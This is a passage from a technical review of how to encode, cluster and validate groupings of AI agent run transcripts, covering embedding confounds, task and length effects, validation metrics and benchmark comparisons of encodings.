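*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) offers a theory of what clusters of embeddings contain. It assumes that each document mixes several topics and draws its words from them, regardless of position. Averaging the document's word vectors then preserves the mixture, so a cluster is a set of documents with similar topics in similar proportions. Modern encoders do more than average word vectors, but Lee and colleagues reproduced, on average, 87.6% of the variance in a document's vector from a weighted sum of its sentence vectors, so the theory is a reasonable guide.

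Take three coding runs. Two fix the same bug in a date parser, but only one agent tests its fix. The third fixes a bug in a matrix library and follows the same procedure as the run that tested. Suppose their transcripts divide up as follows:

| Run | Text about the bug's subject | General agent work | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date bug, tested | 70% (dates) | 25% | 5% |
| Date bug, untested | 70% (dates) | 30% | 0% |
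| Matrix bug, tested | 70% (matrices) | 25% | 5% |

Give each of the four topics a vector of length 1, at right angles to the others, and let each transcript's vector be the weighted sum. The distances are then

same bug, different procedure: √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07

same procedure, different bug: √(0.70² + 0.70²) = 0.99

The two runs that tested their fix are 14 times as far apart as the two runs on the date bug. The distance between two runs on the same subject is √2 times the share of text about testing, and the distance between two runs with the same procedure is √2 times the share about the subject. Runs with the same procedure therefore end up closer only if testing fills more of the transcript than the subject does, which must be rare. The percentages are invented, and real topics overlap. The overlap can bring runs on the same subject even closer together, because the test of a date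 parser is itself full of dates.

Grouping transcripts by subject can show which kinds of task an agent handles badly, but it is a poor way to find agents that skip verification.

### Summarising the run first

A summary can leave the subject out. It also fits the encoder's window, although the language model that writes it still has to process the run. The prompt determines which differences survive. Here is how one-sentence summaries of the first three example traces might look under four prompts:

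| Prompt | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Fix a date-parsing bug | Fix a date-parsing bug | Fix a date-parsing bug |
| What did the agent do? | Found the code, edited it, tested it and submitted | Found the code, tested it, edited it and submitted | Found the code, edited and tested it repeatedly, and submitted |
| Did the agent test its last edit? | Tested the last edit | Did not test the last edit | Tested the last edit |
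| How many rounds of editing were there? | One | One | Three |

The first prompt makes all three traces indistinguishable. The second keeps the order of the steps but reduces three rounds to "repeatedly", so a run with three rounds and a run with twenty could get the same sentence. The third groups Trace 1 with Trace 3, and the fourth groups it with Trace 2. If a prompt asks only what the agent did, the language model may produce any of these summaries, because the prompt doesn't specify which details to include.

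An encoder can lose distinctions that a good summary makes. Encoders handle negation badly, so they may place "tested the last edit" and "did not test the last edit" close together. The second prompt's answers for Traces 1 and 2 pose a similar problem because they contain almost the same words in a different order. A separate yes/no feature is safer here too, and the experimental decision model in Dar's Taxi can supply one for a whole run.

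A longer summary keeps more of a run, but the prompt still affects what gets left out. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for writing a phase-by-phase timeline of each run. The timeline must quote every successful message and diary entry exactly, but need not quote failed calls. If an analyst embedded these timelines, the clusters would probably reflect mostly what the agents said. The timelines can also be up to 10,000 words, or roughly 13,000 tokens, so the longest would again exceed an 8,192-token window.

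### Systems that summarise and then cluster

Systems of this kind existed for conversations before agents became common. Anthropic's Clio (2024), which Dar cites, clusters whole conversations and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy with plain-language descriptions.

*FileGram* (2026) applies the idea to records of work on files. It writes each event as a string of about 50 characters, so a run of 65 events takes about 3,250 characters. A language model divides the run into two to five episodes, such as surveying documents and then drafting a report. It writes a title, a short narrative and a one-sentence summary for each episode. An encoder turns the episode summaries into vectors of 1,024 numbers, and agglomerative clustering groups them into recurring themes.

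FileGram also describes each whole run by 17 numbers and uses them to cluster the runs separately, into at most three groups. These groups reflect ways of working, such as mostly reading or mostly producing files. Keeping the two clusterings separate seems wise, because text is useful for identifying what a run was about and counts for identifying how the work was done.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that compares many runs of a single task, which avoids differences in subject. A language model rewrites logged outputs as prose to remove symbols and formatting. For runs without a success label, the pipeline embeds and clusters the outputs of each part of the agent's workflow, and a language model names the clusters. A person or another model then decides once which cluster is desirable, and that decision labels every run in it. This requires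 few decisions, but a wrong one mislabels a whole cluster. The paper's experiments use pass/fail labels from benchmarks, so they don't test this part of the pipeline.

Other tools look for failures before they cluster anything. Dar describes work by Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, who have a vision-language model explain each failed robot run and then cluster the explanations. Laminar, Docent and LangSmith Engine, three tools for debugging agents, similarly have language models find problems and use clustering only to organise the results. Their clusters can't reveal a pattern that the language model didn't flag as a problem.

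### Letting a language model assign the groups

A language model can also sort runs into groups itself. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, use this to give agents a memory of past work. They want to group runs by workflow, so that an agent can reuse a procedure in a new environment with different tools. The method works as follows:

1. A language model divides five initial runs into clusters and describes each cluster.
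2. For each new run, an encoder finds the four most similar stored runs.
3. GPT-5-mini compares the new run with the clusters of those four, then either adds it to one of them or starts a new cluster.
4. If a cluster has more than 50 runs and its members are too varied, GPT-4.1 splits it.
5. GPT-4.1 writes a reusable "skill" for each cluster, which agents receive along with similar past runs.

This avoids a full table of pairwise distances, but text embeddings still have a lot of influence because GPT-5-mini can only choose among clusters that the encoder has shortlisted. If the encoder favours runs on the same subject, it may not shortlist a run with the same workflow in another environment. The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also truncates its input at 256 tokens by default, so if it receives whole runs, the shortlist depends mostly on how they begin.

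The rule for splitting clusters uses embeddings as well. With every run's vector xᵢ scaled to length 1, it computes

R = ‖(1/n) Σ xᵢ‖

and allows a split when R is below 0.95. If c is the average cosine between different members, R² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c. For a cluster of 51 runs, the threshold corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.90. A cluster that unites one workflow across several environments, which is what Qiu and colleagues want, could easily fall below that and be marked for splitting.

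With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, LifeMem averaged 44.1 across ten environments, including household tasks, web search and customer service. The average was 28.8 without memory and 41.9 for the best competing method. LifeMem also had the highest average with the other two models tested. However, most of the gain over no memory doesn't depend on the clusters. GPT-4o-mini scored 42.8 when given similar past runs without the skills, so the skills added only 1.3 points.

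The order of the runs matters more. In the main experiment, related tasks arrived together, and shuffling them lowered the score from 44.1 to 39.6. Holding runs back and adding them in small batches raised the score with shuffled tasks to 41.6. Qiu and colleagues measure how well agents perform later tasks, not whether the clusters contain runs with the same workflow, so the grouping remains largely untested.

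## Checking that clusters reflect behaviour and not task or length

Clusters of agent runs can look convincing even if the algorithm has only sorted the runs by task or number of steps. Both vary widely between runs and affect almost every encoding, so an analyst who wants to group runs by behaviour has to rule them out as explanations for the clusters.

### How task and length affect clusters

Runs of the same task tend to use the same tools because the task requires them. For example, any agent has to look up a flight booking before changing it. In Dar's data, different models working on the same security warning behaved more alike than one model working on two different warnings.

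*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) measured how well the task alone predicts which runs will fail. It scores predictions by AUROC, the chance that a random failed run ranks above a random successful one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A predictor that used only earlier attempts at the same task reached the range that published methods report, 0.85 to 0.94. Adding the whole current run raised the AUROC by only 0.029. When runs were compared only with other runs of the same task, features of the run reached 0.587, which is not far above guessing. Similarly, a cluster with a higher failure rate than another may simply contain harder tasks.

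Clusters can also separate agents by run length rather than behaviour. In Oderinwale's SWE-bench traces, Claude 4's runs are about five times as long as Agentless's, so an algorithm could probably tell them apart by counting steps. Moatless's runs are about as long as Agentless's, so separating those two would be better evidence of a difference in behaviour.

Task and length are linked confounds because harder tasks take more steps. On 289 tasks that Oderinwale compared, SWE-agent averaged 20.4 steps when it and Agentless both succeeded and 36.8 when both failed. Agentless's script averaged 13.0 steps in both cases. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 coding agents it studied took more steps on harder tasks.

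### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest way to keep clusters from reflecting the task is to cluster each task's runs separately, since the task can't explain differences between runs that share it. This requires many runs per task. Gill and colleagues generated 50 runs of each of 200 customer-service tasks with each of three models, for a total of 30,000 runs. The analyst also has to match clusters across tasks before concluding that a behaviour recurs.

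Comparing runs in pairs needs fewer runs per task. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* compared 71 pairs of frameworks that had at least 300 tasks in common, keeping the task and the model the same. Depending on the model, 84.5% to 95.5% of the comparisons still showed significant differences in behaviour, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain them.

Subtracting the task average lets an analyst pool runs from different tasks. If runs of an easy task average one test and runs of a hard task average four, a run with two tests scores +1 on the easy task and −2 on the hard one. This also requires several runs per task, because each run is part of its own task's average. With only two runs, the adjusted values are always equal and opposite, such as +1 and −1. As with repository averages, subtraction also removes any behaviour that all runs of a task share, such as skipping tests. It requires vectors,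 so it doesn't work with edit distances.

If one agent did most of the runs of a task, the task average will contain that agent's habits. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, address this problem while looking for traits that distinguish models across 27,803 runs. For each feature, they fit

feature = overall mean + task effect + framework effect + model effect + remainder

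and subtract only the task and framework effects. Estimating the model effect at the same time prevents a framework that mostly runs one model from absorbing that model's habits. Their "tasks" are 12 broad categories, such as software engineering and dialogue, so differences in difficulty within a category remain.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 318 adjusted features. They found that 179 were reproducible within a task, 118 of those were also consistent across tasks, and 79 of those also differed enough between models. Only 31 of the 211 action-based features passed all three tests, compared with 48 of the 107 based on word choice. Most action-based features are therefore poor guides to which model an agent uses, though they may still distinguish runs within a task.

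The analyst can control for length by comparing only runs with similar numbers of steps. *Beyond Resolution Rates* describes two 32-step runs of the same task. One agent explored the code, struggled through failed patches and finally got a test to pass. The other patched on its first step and got stuck in a loop. If a clustering separates these two runs, neither task nor length can be the reason.

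However, matching discards every run without a counterpart, and few of Claude 4's runs are likely to be as short as Agentless's. A run that is short for one agent can also be long for another. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), SWE-agent usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands.

Regression on length keeps all the runs. The analyst fits a straight line, a + b × length, to each feature and clusters the residuals. This removes only the linear part of each feature's relationship with length.

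Another option is to cut every run after the same number of steps, though this loses late tests and submissions. The cut-off has to be a fixed number of steps rather than a fraction of the run, because the length of the first half, for example, reveals the full length. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* attributes much of one predictor's gain from fractional cut-offs to this leak.

To test whether clusters carry over to unseen tasks, the analyst forms them on some tasks, assigns runs of other tasks to the nearest cluster, and checks whether the clusters' descriptions still fit. Clusters can pass this test and still reflect run length. Oderinwale's classifier was almost as accurate on unseen tasks, but Claude 4's runs were probably long on those tasks too.

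Comparing whole agents on a shared set of recorded runs avoids confounding by task and length. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability each model assigns to the recorded actions, so every agent gets the same tasks and the same number of steps. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, similarities between agents persisted after controlling for success rate and model size. The method requires access to the models' probabilities, and it can't group an operator's existing runs because it compares agents.

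### When length is part of the behaviour

Removing the effect of length can also remove the behaviour of interest. A version of Trace 1 that goes through the edit-test loop k times has k edits and 2k + 3 steps, so its number of edits is (length − 3)/2. In a collection of such runs, regressing edits on length leaves a residual of 0 for every run, whether the agent went through the loop once or twenty times. Real collections are more varied, so some of the signal would survive, but a run stuck in the loop would still lose much of what makes it stand out.

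*Automata from Agent Traces* used k-means to divide 1,666 failed SWE-agent runs into two clusters. One contains runs stuck in an edit loop, with a length of 99. The other contains runs with a length of 29, nearly all of which reached submission. Sorting by length might have produced much the same clusters, but treating length as a confound here would be a mistake because the loops presumably made the long runs long.

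The same paper tested whether length could explain its predictions of failure. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.659, and structural features had 0.790. Adding length to the structural features left the AUROC at 0.790, and the paper concludes that the signal is structural. However, structural features such as the rate of cycles may themselves contain information about length and task difficulty.

An analyst can cluster the runs with and without the length adjustment, then read the ones that change cluster. To find loops, it also helps to include a feature that stays low for long but varied runs, such as the share of calls that exactly repeat an earlier call.

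### What silhouette scores can decide

The silhouette score, which rewards compact and well-separated clusters, starts from two numbers for each run: its average distance a to the other runs in its cluster, and its average distance b to the runs in the nearest other cluster. The run's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the clustering's score is the average over all runs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

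Silhouette scores from different encodings aren't comparable, because each encoding defines distance differently. For example, the grouping {1, 2, 6}, {3}, {4, 5}, {7, 8} puts traces with the same bag of tools together. With distances between bags, every trace in a shared cluster has a = 0 and scores 1. Trace 3 is alone and scores 0 by convention, so the average is 0.88. With unit-cost edit distance, the same grouping averages only 0.15. The score is higher with bags because they leave out the differences between traces in the same cluster.

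Barbon Junior and colleagues nevertheless ranked encodings partly by silhouette score, along with running time and the number of distinct traces per cluster. Vectors that record only which activities occurred had much better silhouette scores than bigrams and trigrams. For 125 of the 1,091 logs, the best pipeline combined these vectors with DBSCAN and a maximum distance of 0.001 between neighbours. Two different vectors of zeros and ones are at least 1 apart, so those clusters could contain only traces with identical vectors. The ranking therefore favoured an encoding that gives traces the same vector even when their activities differ in order or number.

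A single unusual run can also produce a high silhouette score. In another dataset in *Automata from Agent Traces*, k-means put 122 of 123 failed runs in one cluster and the remaining run in the other, and the score was above 0.75. The score is more useful for comparing numbers of clusters within one encoding.

### Comparing groupings with the adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same runs, so the encodings behind them don't matter. It counts the pairs of runs that share a cluster in both groupings and corrects for chance:

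ARI = (shared − expected) / (average − expected)

Each grouping puts some number of pairs in the same group. "Average" is the mean of these two numbers, and "expected" is their product divided by the total number of pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Grouping | Clusters | Pairs together |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent test its last edit? | {1, 3, 4, 6}, {2, 5}, {7, 8} | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 |
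| Bag of tools | {1, 2, 6}, {3}, {4, 5}, {7, 8} | 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5 |

Both groupings put Trace 1 with Trace 6 and Trace 7 with Trace 8, so they share two pairs. Eight traces make 28 pairs, and the number of shared pairs expected by chance is 8 × 5 / 28 = 1.43. The index is (2 − 1.43)/(6.5 − 1.43) = 0.11. Without the correction for chance, the groupings agree on 19 of the 28 pairs, or 68%, mostly because most pairs are separate in both.

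Grouping the eight traces by length gives the same clusters as the bag of tools, for an index of 1. A quick check for any clustering is to compare it with groups based on length alone and with the task labels. A high index in either comparison is a warning that the clusters may reflect length or task instead of behaviour.

### Stability and outside labels

Resampling tests whether clusters depend on which runs are in the collection. The analyst draws two random samples, each with 80% of the runs, clusters them separately, and computes the adjusted Rand index for the runs that appear in both samples. Clusters that change from sample to sample aren't worth interpreting. Stable clusters can still reflect task or length instead of behaviour, because runs from two different repositories, or long and short runs, may well separate every time.

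Some collections may have no groups to find. Tax (2019) notes in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* that some event logs have no tendency to cluster because their randomness is within traces rather than between them.

Agreement with an outside label shows whether clusters are useful for one purpose. The label could be pass or fail, the agent's name, or a reader's judgement of whether the agent checked its work. Clusters that match the agents' names perfectly, for example, may still mix each agent's careful runs with its careless ones.

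Labels with many values can also appear to explain much of the variation by chance. When *Same Signal, Different Semantics* randomly reassigned its 43 framework labels, they still explained an average of 33% of the variation between configurations. An observed figure had to exceed about 45% to be distinguishable from chance.

De Koninck and colleagues point out that even domain experts often find it hard to validate a clustering. They instead ask experts for pairs of traces that belong together and pairs that don't, and give these to the clustering algorithm. An analyst could hold back some pairs to test the clustering, provided the other pairs don't imply them. For example, if an expert puts A with B and separates B from C, then A and C belong apart.

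### Shuffling the steps

Shuffling tests whether clusters depend on the order of steps. The simplest version keeps each trace's tool counts:

```
1. Cluster the original traces.
2. Put the steps of each trace in random order.
3. Encode and cluster again with the same settings.
4. Compute the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 100 times.
6. For comparison, compute the index between resamples
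   of the original traces.
```

If the shuffled clusters match the originals about as well as the resamples match each other, the clusters depend on counts and length, so they don't support a description of order such as "tests before submitting". A bag of tools always gives this result because shuffling can't change its vectors. Gill and colleagues shuffled the steps for one version of their learned encoder, and its accuracy barely changed.

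A drop in agreement after shuffling is harder to interpret. Two identical runs have an edit distance of 0, but their shuffled versions usually don't, so shuffling adds noise that can break up even clusters based on tool counts. Comparing the original clusters with clusters based on the bag of tools can show whether this happened. If the two match closely, order contributed little despite the drop. With text embeddings, shuffling also leaves traces of the original order, because the output of a test that passed thanks to an earlier edit still contains "passed".

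A stricter shuffle keeps every bigram count as well. Stephen Altschul and Bruce Erickson published the method in 1985 for testing alignments of biological sequences:

```
1. For each symbol, list the symbols that follow it in the trace.
2. From every list except the final symbol's, pick one entry at
   random as the last exit. If the last exits don't lead from
   every symbol to the final symbol, pick again.
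3. Shuffle the other entries and put the last exit at the end.
4. Start at the first symbol and follow the lists, using each
   entry once.
```

In Trace 4, S R E R T R X, the list for R contains E, T and X. X has to come last, because E and T both lead back to R. E and T can come in either order, so the shuffle produces either Trace 4 again or S R T R E R X, which is Trace 5. The other six example traces have only one possible order, so the shuffle never changes them. Analysts should report how many traces the shuffle altered, because a test that alters few traces can't show much.

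| Shuffle that keeps tool counts | Shuffle that keeps bigrams | What the clusters probably depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | Tool counts and length |
| Large change | Little change | Which steps are neighbours |
| Large change | Large change | Order beyond neighbouring steps |

Suppose an analyst describes the cluster containing Trace 4 as "tests its edits". If that description defined the cluster, replacing Trace 4 with Trace 5 would move the run to another cluster. With bigram counts, the run never moves, so the description can't define the cluster.

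### Planting known differences

To find out whether a clustering can detect a particular behaviour, the analyst can plant that behaviour in real traces. Each planted change needs a harmless change of similar size as a control, or the clusters may separate edited traces from unedited ones. Here are three planted changes to Trace 1 and their controls:

| Change to Trace 1 | Result | Edit distance | Bigram cosine |
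|---|---|---|---|
| Swap: test before the edit | S R T E X | 2 | 0.25 |
| Control: read before the search | R S E T X | 2 | 0.50 |
| Loop: two more edit-test rounds | S R E T E T E T X | 4 | 0.75 |
| Control: four more reads | S R R R R R E T X | 4 | 0.45 |
| Argument: edit the test file | S R E T X | 0 | 1.00 |
| Control: edit another code file | S R E T X | 0 | 1.00 |

Under unit-cost edit distance, each planted change is exactly as far from Trace 1 as its control. Bigram cosine distinguishes the swap and the loop from their controls, but neither encoding detects the changed argument.

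On a real collection, the analyst randomly divides the traces into two halves, plants the change in one half and the control in the other, and clusters all the traces together. If each cluster contains about as many planted runs as controls, the clustering has missed the behaviour. The encoding may not capture the planted change, or differences between tasks may have outweighed it. To find out which, the analyst can measure the distance between each altered run and its original, then compute how well that distance separates planted runs from controls, as an AUROC. A value near 0.5 means the distance doesn't distinguish the behaviour from harmless variation.

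Planted changes are easiest to make in sequences of symbols. In a full log, moving a test before the edit may leave a test result that no longer makes sense, and an encoder might detect that inconsistency instead of the new order. Planted behaviour is also tidier than real behaviour, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.

The collection of event logs that Barbon Junior and colleagues used would suit such a test. It includes 140 artificial logs with six kinds of planted anomaly at four frequencies, and 750 in which the underlying process changes partway through. But none of their three ranking measures shows whether the clusters recover those anomalies or changes. In earlier work, they compared ten encodings on anomaly detection, and graph embeddings worked best for classifying the anomalies. However, classifying anomalies after training on labelled examples is easier than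 separating them by clustering, which uses no labels.

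## Direct comparisons of encodings

Researchers can compare encodings directly by applying several to the same runs and measuring how well each one recovers a label that was not used to compute the encoding. Gill et al. and Oderinwale both did this with agent logs, using success as the label, which benchmarks supply for every run.

### Averages, step clusters and a learned encoder

Gill and colleagues compared only runs of the same task, so a classifier couldn't score well just by recognising hard tasks. They used three models and three benchmarks: τ²-Bench for customer service, BFCLv3 for multi-turn function calling, and AgentClinic for medical consultations. Each model attempted each task 50 times. For each model, they kept only test tasks with at least five successes and five failures, which left 13 to 50 tasks for each of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

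A text encoder first turned every action and result into a vector. The simplest representation of a run is the average of its step vectors, which two classifiers took as input. Nearest centroid checks whether a run is closer to the average of the successful runs or of the failed runs, while a support vector machine (SVM) can draw a curved boundary between successful and failed runs.

The next representation replaces each step with its cluster number. A linear classifier then uses n-gram counts from the resulting strings: single symbols for n = 1, single symbols and pairs for n = 2, and all n-grams of up to five symbols for n = 5.

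Precog-RM, the learned encoder, is a small neural network that trains on labelled runs of other tasks. It turns a run into 128 numbers and compares them with the mean success and the mean failure of the run's own task. All the methods had about 33 labelled runs of each test task and ranked the remaining 17 or so. These are the AUROCs, with a calculated mean in the last row:

| Benchmark and model | Average, nearest centroid | Average, SVM | Clusters, n = 1 | Clusters, n = 2 | Clusters, n = 5 | Learned encoder |
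|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.950 |
| τ²-Bench, Qwen3-80B | 0.862 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.884 | 0.930 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.787 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.816 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3, Qwen3-80B | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| BFCLv3, GPT-5-mini | 0.853 | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.873 |
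| AgentClinic, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.744 | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.680 | 0.777 |
| AgentClinic, Qwen3-80B | 0.785 | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.865 |
| AgentClinic, GPT-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.688 | 0.781 |
| Mean | 0.826 | 0.867 | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.878 |

The classifier determines whether averages or step clusters look better. Averages beat single-symbol clusters in six of the nine combinations with the SVM, but lose in seven with nearest centroid. The two classifiers' scores on the same averages differ by 0.042, twice the gap between averages with the SVM and single-symbol clusters. For an analyst who plans to use k-means, nearest centroid is probably the better guide, because both methods rely on the distance to a mean. The comparison is uneven, though, because the classifier for the clusters can learn a weight for every symbol, while nearest centroid learns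 none.

The learned encoder came first in seven combinations, but it had a big data advantage, since for each benchmark it trained on more than 10,000 labelled runs of other tasks. Its training doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. An encoder trained only on τ²-Bench reached 0.619 on AgentClinic, below the 0.678 reached by the same network with random weights. The learned encoder performed much better on unfamiliar models than on unfamiliar benchmarks.

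The encodings only partly explain the low scores on AgentClinic. For 200 consultations per model, Gill and colleagues had the model write its final diagnosis ten more times from the same history. All ten diagnoses got the same grade in only 40% to 61% of the consultations. Even a perfect predictor based on the history would therefore reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95 for these three models. The limit was 0.99 for a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra.

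### Whether the order of steps helped

Adding pairs of steps to the single symbols changed the mean AUROC by −0.001, and using n-grams of up to five steps lowered it by 0.024. Pairs raised the AUROC in three combinations, made no difference in one and lowered it in five.

Only one of the three gains is larger than 0.01, the rise from 0.913 to 0.948 for GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3. BFCLv3 lets a model issue several calls in one message. Gill and colleagues treated each call as a step for the other two models, but for GPT-5-mini they combined all the calls in a message into one step and kept every message without a call as a separate step. A pair of steps could therefore cover many more calls for GPT-5-mini. They attribute the difference to the order in which they processed the data, not to a design choice.

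The paper also tests both definitions on 48 tasks from the other two models, where the results agreed to within 0.01. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the check left out GPT-5-mini, the model that showed the gain. The gain is also less impressive next to the SVM, which scored 0.927 on the same runs without using order. On the 12 BFCLv3 tasks that qualified for all three models, pairs scored 0.936 and the SVM 0.930, but the paper warns against interpreting gaps below about 0.05 there.

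The learned encoder ignores order by design, since nothing in its input marks where a step came in the run. To test this choice, Gill and colleagues trained a version that adds a position vector to each step. Adding positions lowered the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.814 on τ²-Bench runs by Qwen3-80B. When they shuffled the steps of the test runs, the version with positions still scored 0.811, so it had learned almost nothing from the order. These figures come from a single training run each, but training on all nine combinations gave a similar drop, from 0.852 to 0.749.

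The shuffle shows only that one network didn't use order, so order could still be useful. A position vector gives a step's place in the run, such as eighth or fourteenth. A test straight after an edit can therefore have different position vectors in a short run and a long one, and the network has to learn "straight after" from many separate examples. The ablation didn't include an encoding of relative order.

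There are at least three explanations for why order added so little, and the experiment can't choose between them.

The order of tool calls may have little to do with success on these benchmarks. τ²-Bench grades a run on the final state of a database and on what the agent told the customer. An agent that looks up the customer's record before their purchase will often get the same result as one that does the reverse. None of the three benchmarks involves editing and testing code, where the order of calls matters for verification.

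Another possibility is that 33 runs are too few to learn from. The features for n = 5 include all the features for n = 1, so a classifier with enough data could ignore the extra ones and lose nothing. Instead, n = 5 scored 0.024 lower than n = 1, which looks like overfitting. The results with fewer labels also fit this explanation, since both n = 2 and n = 5 did worse than n = 1 when trained on one to eight successes and as many failures. With 33 runs, n = 2 did as well as n = 1. It might do better with a few hundred, but we can't tell from this table.

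The step vectors may also contain much of the order already, because they include tool results, which depend on earlier steps. If so, counting single clusters captures some of the order without counting pairs. Bare tool names don't include results, so these findings don't justify dropping bigrams for sequences of S, R, E, T and X.

### Actions, results and reasoning

The same paper tested which text to embed. When embeddings were averaged, the tool results were largely redundant. Using only the actions lowered the AUROC by 0.012 on average and by 0.048 at most, taking the better of the two classifiers each time. This is useful for logs that keep the calls but not the results, although the actions here included the agent's messages and the arguments of its calls.

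Step clusters were much more sensitive to the choice of text. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on τ²-Bench, clusters of actions and results together reached 0.866, while clusters of results alone reached 0.955, which is higher than the learned encoder's score on the same tasks. This gap of 0.089 is more than twice the largest gain from adding pairs, so the choice of text can matter far more than the choice of n. On AgentClinic with GPT-5-mini, however, clusters of actions and results together scored 0.061 higher than clusters of results alone.

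Qwen3-80B was the only one of the three models that exposed its reasoning, so the test of reasoning text covers one model on 37 τ²-Bench tasks:

| Text in each step | Average | Step clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and results | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Reasoning only | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| All three | 0.906 | 0.852 |

The agent's reasoning predicts success quite well by itself, but adding it to an average that already covers actions and results doesn't improve the prediction. Including reasoning makes the clusters worse, probably because the agent words its thoughts differently each time, which separates steps that did the same thing. If so, it would also be a problem when clustering steps for purposes other than predicting success.

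### Nearest neighbours among coding runs

Oderinwale used a simpler test on 289 coding runs, predicting that each run would have the same outcome as the other run most similar to it. The F1 score combines precision (the share of predicted successes that were correct) with recall (the share of actual successes that were predicted).

| Representation | F1 |
|---|---|
| Structural pattern overlap | 0.347 |
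| Action sequence distance | 0.274 |
| Edit action overlap | 0.256 |
| Narrative description | 0.177 |
| Agent plan description | 0.155 |
| Random neighbour | 0.13 to 0.24 |

Oderinwale doesn't define the five representations beyond these labels. "Action sequence distance" is presumably a form of edit distance between the sequences. "Structural pattern overlap" may compare shared n-grams or the merged symbols from byte-pair encoding, and "edit action overlap" may compare the kinds of changes in the final patches. Without definitions, nobody can repeat the test or tell which property made the first one do better than the others.

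The order of the table is plausible, and it fits the evidence that text embeddings tend to capture a run's subject. Both kinds of description scored within the range of a random neighbour. But the absolute scores are poor, even for the winner. The number of runs matches Claude 3.5's runs in SWE-agent, which solved 69 of 289 tasks, or 23.9%. If these are the runs in the test, a random neighbour should have an F1 of about 0.24, which is the top of the range in the table. A rule that predicts success for every run would have a precision of 0.239 and a recall of 1, and so

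F1 = 2 × 0.239 × 1 / (0.239 + 1) = 0.39

That beats every representation. The gaps are also small in absolute terms. If each method predicted about 69 successes, structural patterns would have got 24 right, the sequence distance 19, and a random neighbour 16 or 17. A five-run difference is weak evidence for preferring one encoding to another.

The scores are so much worse than those of Gill and colleagues partly because the neighbours come from other tasks. If each of the 289 runs attempts a different task, the most similar run may have followed the same procedure on a much easier bug.

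In the same paper, language models also compared each agent's response with the correct patch. Nearest-neighbour prediction from their judgements gave an F1 of 0.363 for GPT-4o, 0.246 for GPT-4o mini, 0.167 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.000 for Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the judge therefore affected F1 more than changing the representation did. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than structural patterns, even though it was given the correct patch.

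In a separate test, language models answered the kind of structural query that ProcGrep handles, such as whether an action is missing from a run. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a mean F1 of 0.278. ProcGrep scored 1 because Oderinwale used its answers as the ground truth, and the models may have interpreted some queries differently. Still, when a feature can be defined exactly, such as "no test after the last edit", computing it from the symbols seems safer than asking a language model.

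### Predicting success and finding groups

Procedural features from the same collection of coding runs predicted success poorly but identified the agent very well. An encoding's measured performance can therefore depend heavily on the label used to test it. Neither label suits an analyst who wants to find groups of runs that behave alike.

In Traces 1 and 2, only one agent tested its edit, but both runs succeed if both fixes are correct. A bag of tools gives the two runs the same vector. This doesn't make it worse at predicting success, but an analyst couldn't use it to find untested edits. More generally, if two behaviours succeed equally often, distinguishing them doesn't improve an encoding's results in these tests. This is a realistic worry for coding agents. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* found that testing after a modification was associated with success in some configurations and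 with failure in others.

The reverse can happen too, because a classifier and a clustering algorithm use vectors differently. Take four runs with two features each:

| Run | First feature | Second feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Failure |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | Success |
| C | 1 | 0 | Failure |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | Success |

A classifier can learn to use only the second feature, which gives an AUROC of 1. k-means has no labels, so the first feature dominates its distances. With two clusters, it groups A with B and C with D, so each cluster contains one success and one failure. A high AUROC shows that the vectors contain the information, but clusters will reflect it only if it also accounts for much of the distance between runs. The average step vectors of Gill and colleagues have 6,144 numbers, so they could easily contain a useful signal that k-means would miss.

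Their learned encoder deals with this by separating runs mainly by outcome, which may make it even less suitable for exploring behaviour. Training pulls all the failures of a task towards one average, whether the agent gave up early, misread the request or got stuck in a loop. Clustering the encoder's vectors would probably reproduce the pass/fail labels, which the analyst already has.

Labels closer to behaviour would make a better test. Keren and colleagues came nearer to this when they checked whether a medoid's neighbours shared its purpose under weighted and unit costs, but they checked only a few clusters.

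### Simulated careers

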